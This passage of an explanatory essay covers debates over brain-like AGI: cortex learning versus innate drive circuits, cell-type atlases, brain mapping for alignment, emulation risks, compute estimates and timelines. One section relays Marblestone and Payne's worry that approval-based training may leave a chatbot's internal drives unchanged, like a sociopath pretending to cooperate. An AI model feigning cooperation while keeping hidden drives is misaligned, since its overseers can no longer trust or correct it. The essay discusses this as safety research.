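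The limit applies only to networks that start with a sensible balance of size and data. The networks in self-driving cars don't, because they have to fit in the car. According to the post, Tesla's onboard computer can hold at most about 32 billion parameters, while a brain has well over 100 trillion synapses. Size could therefore explain much more of the gap in self-driving cars.

Better algorithms have closed the gap in some narrow areas. EfficientZero V2 learns a model of a game and plans with it. After two hours of play, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games, partly by reusing old experience and imagining what would happen next. Byrnes doesn't think efficiency gained this way should count for much in a comparison with people. AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself, and he would still care about that number if nearly all of them had taken place "in its head". A person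 imagining a game isn't taking in new information, so people have to fit both rehearsal and new experience into the same lifetime.

Byrnes also posed a challenge to the post's author that avoids most of the unfair comparisons. In it, any general learning algorithm gets eighteen years of virtual worlds, videos and books, then thirty hours of driving practice. He says no existing algorithm could then drive like a person, because otherwise somebody would have built self-driving cars that way. The author conceded that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, but gave 60% odds that a much larger relative of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

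The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since both think something is missing. The post predicts that what is missing will consist of familiar parts, such as learned world models and better continual learning. That may well be right, but nobody has yet combined those parts into a general learner, so we don't yet know whether they will be enough. The gap also doesn't show whether the brain's advantage comes from its learning rule, its architecture, its innate drives or some mixture.

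### Which resemblance the argument needs

Neuroscience would be unnecessary only if engineers could independently invent an algorithm that learns what a brain learns from roughly the same experience.

Researchers have mostly shown that trained networks partially resemble adult brains, which doesn't establish that the two are alike in other ways. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) reports that a simplified, layer-by-layer form of credit assignment doesn't seem to harm a network's match to the visual cortex, so a good match is weak evidence about how the brain assigns credit. For architecture, the link between attention and hippocampal memory is promising but covers only one component. For learning, distributional reinforcement learning has been a success in reward prediction, but there is nothing comparable yet for the cortex.

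Machine learning could still reach AGI first by a route that doesn't resemble the brain at all. Neuroscience would then have been no obstacle to AGI, but the result wouldn't be brain-like. The dopamine case shows that engineers can find a piece of the brain's algorithm before neuroscientists do. Nobody knows how many of the remaining pieces they could find the same way.

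## Learning circuits and innate drive circuits: which will be understood first

Byrnes expects researchers to work out how the cortex learns before they work out how the hypothalamus and brainstem produce human motives. He would much prefer the opposite order, because engineers who had only the learning algorithm could build a very capable system without knowing how to give it a drive such as compassion. Marblestone shares most of Byrnes's picture of the brain, but he suspects that innate rewards and other training signals also make the brain such a good learner. If so, understanding the cortex wouldn't be enough to build AGI.

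### Why the cortex may come first

Part of Byrnes's case is that researchers with a talent for algorithms mostly ignore the hypothalamus and brainstem, except where these connect directly to the learning parts, as the dopamine neurons do. They study how a reward changes what an animal has learned, but rarely how the brain calculates the reward. Hunger is an exception, because obesity research gives people a reason to study it.

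He also thinks the cortex is an easier problem. If cortical uniformity is true, researchers have one learning algorithm to find there, whereas the Steering Subsystem contains many circuits that do unrelated things. In the comments on TsviBT's essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes estimates that the Steering Subsystem has a few thousand distinct groups of neurons and says that researchers carefully characterise about ten more each year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years.

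That is a rough guess, and nobody needs all 3,000. If 100 of them mattered for kindness, ten years would be enough, provided researchers knew which 100 to study. They don't know, which is the main reason Byrnes wants wiring maps.

The order he predicts is far from certain, even by his own account, because he says reverse-engineering the brain's learning parts could plausibly take a decade or two but might take longer. A few well-funded laboratories could also speed up work on the hypothalamus considerably.

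### Rules that evolution wrote by hand

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes compares the Steering Subsystem to "business logic", the programmers' term for code that spells out particular real-world rules, such as which extra form a company in California must attach to its tax return. When an animal is undernourished, for example, its hypothalamus makes it feel hungry, starts rewarding the cortex for finding food, reduces fertility and growth, and dulls pain. A theorist couldn't derive that list from a general principle of learning.

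The Steering Subsystem also has its own sensory processing. For vision, the superior colliculus in the brainstem has innate circuits that detect faces and threats. Byrnes argues that the brain needs these circuits as well as the visual cortex. The visual cortex learns from scratch, so the neurons that come to represent an approaching bird will differ from one mouse to the next. Genes can't connect those neurons to an escape circuit in advance, so innate reactions such as escape have to be triggered by innate detectors.

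This makes many human motives hard to explain. In his Asterisk essay, Marblestone says he would feel ashamed if he made a mistake in front of a scientist he admired. No innate detector can recognise an admired scientist, yet the shame seems to depend on innate circuits.

### From a flinch to the word "spider"

Byrnes's answer is that the brain contains circuits he calls Thought Assessors, which learn to predict what the Steering Subsystem is about to do. Marblestone explained the idea to Patel with a spider:

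1. Something small and dark skitters towards a person. Innate visual circuits detect it, and the person flinches.
2. A group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, receives signals from the cortex and learns to predict the flinch shortly before it happens.
3. The cortex has meanwhile learned a concept of spiders. Its spider neurons are often active just before a flinch, so the predictor comes to rely on them.
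4. Somebody says, "There's a spider on your back." Nothing has skittered, but the words activate the spider neurons. The predictor signals that a flinch is coming, which can set off the innate reaction.

The predictor could learn by the same error-correcting rule as the toy network in the first section, with the flinch as the correct answer. Suppose it has two inputs, one active for spiders and one active for kitchens. Both weights start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and a flinch counts as 1. The person sees a spider in the kitchen and flinches, so both weights rise to 0.5. On the next visit there is no spider and no flinch. The predictor outputs 0.5 when the correct answer is 0, so the kitchen weight falls to 0.25. After many visits of both kinds, the spider weight approaches 1 and the kitchen weight approaches 0.

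Evolution therefore only had to supply the flinch and the predictor, and the brain can learn the concept from experience. Byrnes proposes hundreds or thousands of these assessors, mostly in and around the striatum. One would predict how rewarding a thought is overall, while others would predict things like tears or goosebumps. The Steering Subsystem could then use their predictions to calculate rewards.

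Some evidence from animals supports this. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each of which sends signals to a different compartment of the mushroom body, a centre for learning. That is roughly the wiring one would expect if the fly trains many separate predictors. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches a song the bird has memorised from a tutor. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals.

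The songbird result shows that a brain can calculate rewards from something it has learned, but not that people acquire shame or friendship through Thought Assessors. Marblestone acknowledges that Byrnes hasn't fully worked out the biology or the algorithm.

### Where the cell types are

Nine studies published in December 2023 together form an atlas of the mouse brain with more than 5,300 cell types, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Cell Atlases Reveal Untold Variety in the Brain and Beyond* (2023). Researchers sorted the cells by which genes were active in them. Richard Masland, who had studied the retina's many cell types, once estimated that the cortex might contain as many as 1,000 types. But the atlas showed the greatest variety of neurons deep in the brain, in places such as the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem.

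Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a review that has not been through peer review, interpret this using Byrnes's two subsystems. They say the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum mostly repeat the same cell types with modest local variations, while most small regions of the hypothalamus and brainstem have highly distinctive cells of their own. They propose that the two subsystems follow different versions of one formula:

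number of cell types = c × (number of neurons)^a

Here c is a constant, and the exponent a is below 1 for the learning regions and above 1 for the steering regions. With invented exponents of 0.2 and 1.2, a learning region with ten times as many neurons would have 1.6 times as many cell types, while a steering region would have 16 times as many. On this account, evolution enlarged the human cortex mainly by adding more cells of existing types.

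Marblestone told Patel that innate circuits would need many cell types because two neurons that must connect without any learning need molecules that let them recognise each other. A learned circuit can start with fairly generic cells and store what makes it different in the strengths of its synapses.

The atlases are also relevant to the older dispute about whether the cortex is uniform. In 2014 Marcus, Marblestone and Dean suggested that the cortex might look uniform only because nobody had detailed molecular data. Researchers now have much of that data, and the cell types largely repeat across the cortex. This makes the cortex look more uniform than the 2014 argument implied, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because similar cells could still connect differently, and molecules that guided their wiring during development might no longer be present in an adult.

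The evidence about the order of discovery is helpful but indirect. A larger number of specialised parts should take longer to understand one by one. But a count of cell types doesn't show what the cells do, and many of those in the brainstem probably deal with things an AGI can ignore. Chen and Macosko give the example of swallowing, which requires dozens of muscles to contract in sequence while other circuits track breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway. Their review also starts from Byrnes's framework, so it isn't an independent test of that framework.

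Mice may be a poor guide to human motives too. Byrnes worries that the drives behind human social life differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. Until recently, single-cell knowledge of the hypothalamus came only from animals, according to Columbia University's *Researchers at Columbia’s Naomi Berrie Diabetes Center Illuminate the Complexity*, which announced a census of human hypothalamic cells from development into adulthood. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Sheds Light on Development and Evolution of the Human Hypothalamus* (2025) describes later work to identify which genetic features of the hypothalamus all mammals share and which have changed in humans. Researchers could use these studies to identify where mouse circuits are likely to be a poor guide to human ones.

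### A circuit for loneliness

Mice that have spent time alone interact more than usual when they rejoin other mice. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard studied why, and Marblestone cites the study in Asterisk as evidence that the hypothalamus shapes social behaviour. The researchers found two directly connected groups of neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus. One group is active while a mouse is isolated and drives it to seek company. The other becomes active when the mouse is reunited with others and helps to satisfy its need for company, much as eating satisfies hunger. The sight, sound and smell of other mice weren't enough to satisfy this need without touch.

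The core of this drive would be simple to program as a variable that rises while an agent is alone, falls when it touches another agent, and makes company more rewarding when it is high. The hard part was finding the right neurons and cue. This fits Byrnes's view that individual drives are understandable but that there are a great many to study.

Touch is also the kind of simple cue his theory requires. A Thought Assessor that learned to predict the effects of touch might eventually respond to a friend's voice or letter. But nobody has shown that human loneliness works this way. Giving an AGI a loneliness drive also wouldn't make it kind, because an agent can want company without caring about its companions' welfare.

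### Which drives intelligence needs

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes divides the possible contents of a Steering Subsystem into three categories:

| Category | Examples | Does he expect AGI to have them? |
|---|---|---|
| A: needed for general intelligence | Curiosity, attention to people and language, signals that help set up the learning parts | Yes |
| B: everything else in a typical human | Compassion, guilt, disgust, hunger, fear of spiders | Only if researchers work out how they function and persuade developers to include them |
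| C: anything a programmer might invent | A drive to increase a bank balance or design a better solar cell | Yes, unless somebody persuades developers otherwise |

He thinks curiosity matters most at the start of training. An experienced system can learn that seeking information is useful, but a new one knows nothing and needs an innate drive to seek it. Curiosity may not be enough, because a system with no other guidance might go on finding patterns in the shapes of clouds forever. Human newborns seem to have innate mechanisms that draw their attention to faces and speech.

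Byrnes's main evidence that category B is unnecessary comes from people whose social instincts are unusual. He has known high-functioning sociopaths who understood science and carried out elaborate plans. If an AI could do everything they can, he says, everyone would call it AGI. Autistic people and people with schizophrenia also have general intelligence, as does a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and largely lacks negative social emotions.

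These cases are good evidence that general intelligence doesn't require typical human compassion or guilt, but weaker evidence that it requires almost no social instincts. Each group differs from the norm in its own way and keeps many drives that the others may lack, so general intelligence might develop without some of these drives but not without nearly all of them. Byrnes notes that sociopaths are more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys, so they have some social drives, which may have helped them learn language as children.

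SM is also an awkward example because Byrnes places the amygdala in the Learning Subsystem, so SM may lack some Thought Assessors but have intact innate drives. If so, her case shows that a person can be intelligent without those assessors, but it is weaker evidence about whether the same is true without the drives.

### If training signals are the brain's advantage

Marblestone's hunch extends beyond social instincts. He told Patel that machine learning tends to use simple loss functions (training objectives such as the error in predicting the next word), whereas evolution may have produced many complicated ones that train different brain areas at different stages of development. Together they would act as a curriculum that guides an animal towards what it needs to learn.

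His Asterisk essay describes a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that shows how this could help. The model starts with an innate detector for events in which one thing makes another move, and it labels whatever caused the movement as a hand. If it can also detect faces, it can learn to tell where somebody is looking by using the assumption that eyes tend to look towards hands. A child who can follow a parent's gaze can then learn from other people much more easily, for example by working out which object the parent is naming.

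Such signals could also explain how a small genome supports so much learning. Patel pointed out that a reward function can be a single line of code, so a thousand of them would take up very little space. This shows only that the idea is possible, since a compact learning algorithm would also fit in a small genome. Zador has a related interest in how animals coordinate many objectives at once, according to The Transmitter (2024).

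Byrnes and Marblestone interpret the evolutionary evidence differently. Byrnes emphasises the size of the telencephalon, which consists mostly of cortex and striatum and makes up 87% of a human brain, 79% of a chimpanzee's, 51% of a chicken's and 22% of a frog's. He concludes that flexible intelligence needs a very large Learning Subsystem. Marblestone thinks the mouse and human cortex have a lot in common, and leans towards the view that changes in social instincts made a larger cortex more useful to our ancestors. Both could be right, because a larger cortex would be more useful to an animal with an innate tendency to learn from others.

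People with unusual social instincts provide some evidence against Marblestone here. They reach general intelligence with about as much experience as other people, so typical social instincts can't fully explain why people learn so efficiently. But they presumably still have most of the signals that train vision, movement and prediction, so this evidence doesn't test his broader claim about loss functions.

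Byrnes and Marblestone also disagree less than it first appears. Byrnes's category A already includes reward and error signals for particular parts of the Learning Subsystem, although he describes that item as vague. Marblestone told Patel that the drives needed for capability were probably "pretty minimal" compared with everything in the human brain. He noted that language models learned language without eye contact, and thought a system already trained on text might need even fewer drives. Neither man settles how many training signals are essential.

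If AGI needed only five innate drives, all as familiar as curiosity, engineers could probably invent adequate versions, and the cortex would remain the main obstacle. If it needed 300 obscure ones, finding them at ten a year would take 30 years, unless engineers found substitutes by trial and error. Drive circuits could then delay AGI even after researchers understood the cortex.

A long list might also undermine Byrnes's prediction about which circuits will be understood first. He expects AI developers to neglect the hypothalamus and brainstem because he thinks they can build AGI without understanding most of the circuits there. If those circuits made AI more capable, companies would have a strong commercial reason to study them. They might still ignore the circuits behind compassion, unless those also helped a system learn.

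### Why both want brain maps

Byrnes supports brain mapping because he expects it to help much more with drives than with the cortex. Much of the wiring in the Steering Subsystem is the innate design, whereas a map of the cortex mostly records what one animal has learned. A map would help laboratories like Dulac's decide which cells to study next, especially if it also showed the cells' neuropeptides and receptors, but he doesn't expect it to reveal which neurons produce compassion.

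In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose mapping five brains, from a male and a female mouse, the prairie vole, the naked mole-rat and the highly territorial tree shrew. They suggest that circuits all these animals share might be basic to mammals, while those that differ might help to explain the animals' social behaviour. In the project's fourth year, AI safety researchers would join a public event to search the maps for steering circuits.

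Marblestone and Payne hope these circuits will provide a model for the motives of AI systems. They argue that training a chatbot on people's approval or disapproval shapes its behaviour but seems to leave its internal drives unchanged. They compare the danger to that of a sociopath who pretends to be cooperative.

The comparison would produce useful leads but would be hard to interpret. Voles and mice differ in diet, senses and much else besides pair-bonding, and one brain per species wouldn't show how much individuals vary. Researchers would still have to change the activity of a candidate circuit and see whether the animal's behaviour changed. Even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligence, according to Asterisk's essay.

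### The case against emulation research

TsviBT argues in an essay that research towards whole brain emulation does more harm than good by default. A finished emulation of a human could be enormously valuable, TsviBT thinks, because it would have human values and might help prevent an AI catastrophe. But researchers would first produce partial emulations and tools for making more, which AI developers could use to build something powerful that lacked human values. TsviBT thinks solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would be harmful, and that a project is much more likely to stop in that range than to finish.

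Researchers might build a mouse emulation only as a step towards a human one, for example, but somebody else could copy the simulated cortex, make it vastly larger and train it for other purposes. Using machine learning to fill gaps in the data would add to the danger, since it is easier to find a substitute that works than one that works the way a human brain does.

One reader replied that AI companies are already improving their systems without brain research, so leaks would hardly matter. TsviBT answered that the case for emulation assumes a simulated human could do something important that the companies' AI can't. If so, the research must eventually put that ability into a computer, where others could copy it. This is a good reply, but it shows only that a leak would be valuable, not that a partial emulation would contain that ability.

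Byrnes mostly agrees with the essay about projects that aim at full emulation, but makes an exception for brain mapping. He says small studies have already measured nearly everything that a whole-brain map would measure about the cortex's local circuits. He also doubts that anyone could get much from a detailed simulation they didn't understand. He says even the fastest modern computer couldn't simulate the 1972 game Pong, transistor by transistor, in real time. He thinks developers can build AGI without understanding human social drives, so he doesn't expect that understanding to arrive in time unless somebody deliberately works on it.

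TsviBT concedes that the argument is mainly about emulation and is a little inclined to believe that mapping alone could be beneficial. But TsviBT distrusts anyone who offers a large gain in safety for a small acceleration of AI, because earlier bargains like this turned out badly. TsviBT compares such offers to cars on a used-car lot, where one may be good but buyers can't tell which. Byrnes replies that past failures are a reason to examine each proposal sceptically, not to reject them all. He is right that a poor record can't settle the merits of a particular map, but it does justify demanding strong evidence that the map would be safe.

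That evidence is harder to provide because Byrnes and Marblestone value maps for partly conflicting reasons. Byrnes considers a whole-brain map fairly safe because he thinks it would reveal little about how the cortex learns, while Marblestone hopes it would reveal a good deal. If it does, or if Marblestone is right that training signals are the brain's main advantage, the map could speed up AGI as well as safety research.

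Mapping less of the brain might reduce the risk. Marblestone told Patel that researchers may not need to map every neuron in a human brain, and that he wants a map of the human Steering Subsystem alongside complete maps of mice and other small mammals. That plan would leave out the human cortex, but also most of the human brain areas where Byrnes expects to find Thought Assessors. Researchers might then learn which innate signals people have without learning how those signals become attached to ideas such as friendship.

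## Expert estimates of when brain-like AGI could arrive

Byrnes is one of the few people to have put dates specifically on brain-like AGI. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, published by September 2020, he guessed that today's vague understanding of the cortex would develop into full AGI "soon", adding "few decades?" in brackets. In 2022 he wrote that researchers might well do this within the next decade or two, or by about 2042. In the January 2026 revision of *Two subsystems*, he expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, or between 2031 and 2051, but adds that it might take less time or more.

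These estimates overlap too much to show whether he has become more optimistic. None of them comes from a calculation. His range is still twenty years wide after more than five years of further study.

Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George have both tried to build brain-like systems, but their work gives little basis for a date. Byrnes credits Hawkins with accepting that his research leads towards AGI, and describes the path as "of unknown length". Two decades of Hawkins's work have got as far as recognising household objects, so extrapolating from it would be guesswork. For why he thinks the engineering will be quick, Byrnes refers readers to his 2024 reply to George, which argues that AGI safety requires planning ahead.

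At the other extreme, some neuroscientists expect that understanding the human brain will take centuries. Byrnes reports their view without naming any of them, and he thinks they have in mind a much larger job than building AGI.

### What neuroscientists expect

A survey gives better evidence of what neuroscientists think, although its questions were about whole brain emulation rather than AGI. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports answers from 312 neuroscientists, collected between August and October 2024. Of these, 279 had presented work at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, and 33 were experts on how the brain stores memories. The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal workings so closely that nobody could tell their behaviour apart. Respondents gave the years by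 which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that somebody would have emulated a worm, a mouse and a human.

| Species | Median year for 10% confidence | Median year for 50% confidence | Median year for 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The dates for humans are less precise than they look. Respondents had to choose from a list of years that jumps from 2095 to 2125, then to 2150 and 2200, so an answer of 2125 could mean anything from about 2110 to 2137. Only 7.3% of the COSYNE group and 12.1% of the memory experts responded, and about a quarter of those who did didn't finish. The invitation said only that the survey was about the neuroscience of memory, so at least enthusiasts for emulation had no special reason to take part.

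These dates are not estimates for brain-like AGI, which doesn't have to reproduce any individual's memories. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to arrive before a human emulation.

The mouse date is probably more relevant to AGI than the human one. A faithful emulation of a mouse brain would contain a working copy of a mammal's learning algorithm, which researchers could enlarge or take apart in software. If cortical uniformity is true, that algorithm might be most of what they need from the cortex. On that assumption, someone who accepts the median estimate of 2065 for a mouse should expect brain-like AGI to be possible not long afterwards. It could be possible much earlier if theorists work out the algorithm before anyone emulates a mouse.

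The answers also suggest that neuroscientists expect a lot of work after the wiring maps are finished. A worm emulation in 2045 would come 59 years after the worm's map. MIT's McGovern Institute says researchers expect a mouse map to take another 10 to 15 years, which would leave more than two decades before the survey's median date for a mouse emulation.

Respondents thought recordings would help with some of that work. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that researchers could in theory emulate an animal, including its memories, from its preserved brain and recordings of other members of its species. The median rose to 62% if researchers had also recorded from the animal itself before it died. These estimates give some support for collecting recordings as well as maps, though the question was about recovering one animal's memories rather than finding a learning algorithm.

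### How much computing a childhood takes

Even a correct algorithm would be useless for now if it needed more computing power than anyone could afford. The "lifetime anchor" is a way to estimate how much it would need. It comes from a 2020 draft report on AI timelines by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and it assumes that training an AGI takes about as much computation as a human brain performs between birth and adulthood:

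training computation = operations per second × seconds of life

Researchers count the operations in FLOP, single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) starts from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each passing on 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce each event, matching the brain takes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith judges it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second is enough.

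Cotra takes adulthood to begin at 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds. The last column of the table shows how long the training would take at the speed of AlphaStar's training, which used about 10²³ FLOP in 14 days. AlphaStar is a DeepMind system that plays the video game StarCraft II.

| Estimate for the brain | FLOP per second | FLOP in 30 years | Time at AlphaStar's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest combination of Carlsmith's inputs | 10¹³ | 10²² | 1.4 days |
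| Byrnes's preferred figure | 10¹⁴ | 10²³ | 14 days |
| Carlsmith's "more likely than not" figure | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 140 days |
| Highest combination of Carlsmith's inputs | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 38 years |

Cotra estimated that 10²⁴ FLOP would have cost about $10 million in 2019. She gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast, partly because such a low cost implied that somebody could already have trained a transformative AI. She also multiplied the total by about 1,000, reasoning that human inventions tend to be less efficient than their biological counterparts and that existing neural networks need far more training. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* explains that most of her forecast came from other anchors, based on neural networks.

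Byrnes replies to the first point that nobody could have trained an algorithm that nobody had discovered. He also thinks the factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith had already converted the brain's activity into computer operations. Byrnes estimated that a computer performing 10¹⁵ FLOP a second would use about 200 kilowatts, compared with the brain's 20 watts, so the comparison already makes the computer 10,000 times less efficient.

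This is a good reply if engineers have the brain's algorithm, which Byrnes explicitly assumes they do. If they have to rely on something closer to today's networks, Cotra's reasons for expecting much more computation still apply.

Byrnes thinks the computing requirement is lower still, because an engineer who understands an algorithm doesn't have to simulate the cells that run it. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) compares this with emulating a Super Nintendo, which ran at about 3 megahertz, on a PC. One programmer struggled to reproduce the console perfectly in real time on a 3-gigahertz PC, but less faithful emulators had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC from 2023 could run a human-level AGI at human speed, once people had spent a few years making the algorithm efficient.

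A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* pointed out that graphics cards reach their advertised speeds only on dense tables of numbers, whereas few of the brain's synapses are active at any moment. Memory is also a problem. Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of learned information, but raised this to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised thousands of books. Jacob Cannell thinks that training an AGI would take about 1,000 graphics cards, mainly because of memory.

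Training brain-like AGI on a single card is less plausible than running it on one. The card in Byrnes's example performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP a second, so it would take 38 years to perform 10²³ FLOP, his figure for the brain. He guesses that training would take a couple of weeks, which is only enough time for about 10²⁰ FLOP. He may be right that a sensible program would need a thousandth as much computation as the brain, but nobody can check until someone writes one.

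The case that hardware isn't the main obstacle doesn't depend on any of this, because a large company could easily afford 1,000 cards or a $10 million training run. The case would fail if the brain's computation were near the top of Carlsmith's range and each full-length experiment were hundreds of times more expensive. The calculation also covers only one successful training run. If people can't work out the algorithm and have to train huge numbers of candidates to find it, the search could cost vastly more.

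Training could take too long even if money isn't a problem. Suppose ten copies of a partly trained system each spend an hour learning something different. If engineers can merge what the copies learned, they can shorten the training by adding more copies. If they can't, one copy has to learn everything in sequence, and engineers can shorten the training only by running that copy faster. Some learning has to happen in order anyway, since a student needs multiplication before advanced algebra. To get thirty years of experience in 140 days, the system would have to run about 80 times faster than a person, and it isn't certain that an algorithm copied from the brain could run that fast.

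### A simple timing model

The lifetime anchor helps to estimate how long the engineering would take, but not when the algorithm will be discovered. In 2021 Byrnes thought it plausible, meaning more than 25% likely, that researchers would go from understanding the algorithm to training it on an industrial scale in less than ten years. Deep learning took seven years to get from AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-2, a language model with more than a billion parameters, in 2019. He expected brain-like systems to develop faster because they could reuse much of the same equipment and expertise. By January 2026 he expected the engineering to add only a couple of years.

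The model below starts from the end of 2026 and assumes engineering takes 4 years. The other durations are invented, except the 10 years for data, which matches the early end of the forecast for a mouse map.

- **Theory-first:** theorists need 12 years and no new data.
- **Data-first:** theorists also need 12 years. They can do the first 6 with existing papers while others collect data for 10 years, but the last 6 have to wait for the data.
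- **Machine learning:** engineers find an equivalent algorithm by 14 years of trial and error, without neuroscience.

On the data-first view, for example, the finish date is 2026 + 10 + 6 + 4 = 2046.

| Position | Finish date | If data collection takes half as long | If neuroscience theory takes half as long | If engineering takes half as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory-first | 2042 | 2042 | 2036 | 2040 |
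| Data-first | 2046 | 2042 | 2043 | 2044 |
| Machine learning | 2044 | 2044 | 2044 | 2035 |

The machine-learning row changes so much in the last column because the trial and error counts as engineering. In the data-first row, cutting data collection from 10 years to 5 saves only 4 years, because theorists would still need 6 years to work through the existing papers. If machine-learning researchers were already on course to build a system in 2044, the same cut would bring the first system forward by 2 years, to 2042.

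The estimated date depends more on the guess about how long theory will take than on the choice of position. Putting Byrnes's five, twenty and a hundred years into the theory-first row gives 2035, 2050 and 2130. The model can show which kind of work would save time under each view, but its dates are no more reliable than that guess. It also assumes that engineers can supply suitable innate drives in the meantime.

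### What automated research could speed up

AI systems that do research could shorten some of these steps much more than others. OpenAI said in "Research acceleration" (September 2026) that it had built an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its priorities. People had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's "OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI" (September 2026).

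Coding is the easiest part of brain-like AGI to hand over to AI agents. Once somebody has a candidate algorithm, agents could write fast code for it, find the bugs and try different settings. They could also test many combinations of learning rule, architecture and objective, so the search by trial and error would take much less human labour, though not less computing power.

AI's contribution to theory is less certain. An AI system can read far more of the literature on the cortex than any person, and the theory-first view implies that this literature contains the answer. But the system would also have to recognise a good idea. In "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't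 establish much, and neither was about neuroscience, but they suggest that in mid-2026 agents' judgement lagged behind their coding.

AI would help some parts of brain mapping more than others. It could improve the software that traces neurons, but somebody would still have to prepare and photograph all the tissue. It could also help design faster microscopes or keep them running with fewer staff, though laboratories would still have to build and pay for them. Animal experiments are even harder to speed up. Better software can choose the next experiment and analyse results overnight, but it can't shorten the weeks a mouse may need to learn a skill.

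If AI made theory and engineering five times faster but only cut data collection from 10 years to 8, the model's estimate of the remaining work would fall from 16 years to 3.2 on the theory-first view, from 18 to 3.6 on the machine-learning view, and from 20 to 10 on the data-first view. (These speedups are also invented, and 2026's systems are probably far from achieving them.) Data collection would take up 8 of the 10 years on the data-first view, so if that view is right, automated research would make new measurements a more serious bottleneck than they are now.

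An AI that made theoretical work five times faster might itself be close to AGI, without being brain-like. AI companies are also likely to use their best systems to improve their own methods before using them to study the cortex, so the machine-learning route to AGI would probably speed up first.

Automated research could also help settle the argument between the first two positions. If capable systems spent several years searching the published literature and testing what they found, and still produced no algorithm that learned like a young animal, the claim that the existing papers are enough would be much harder to defend.
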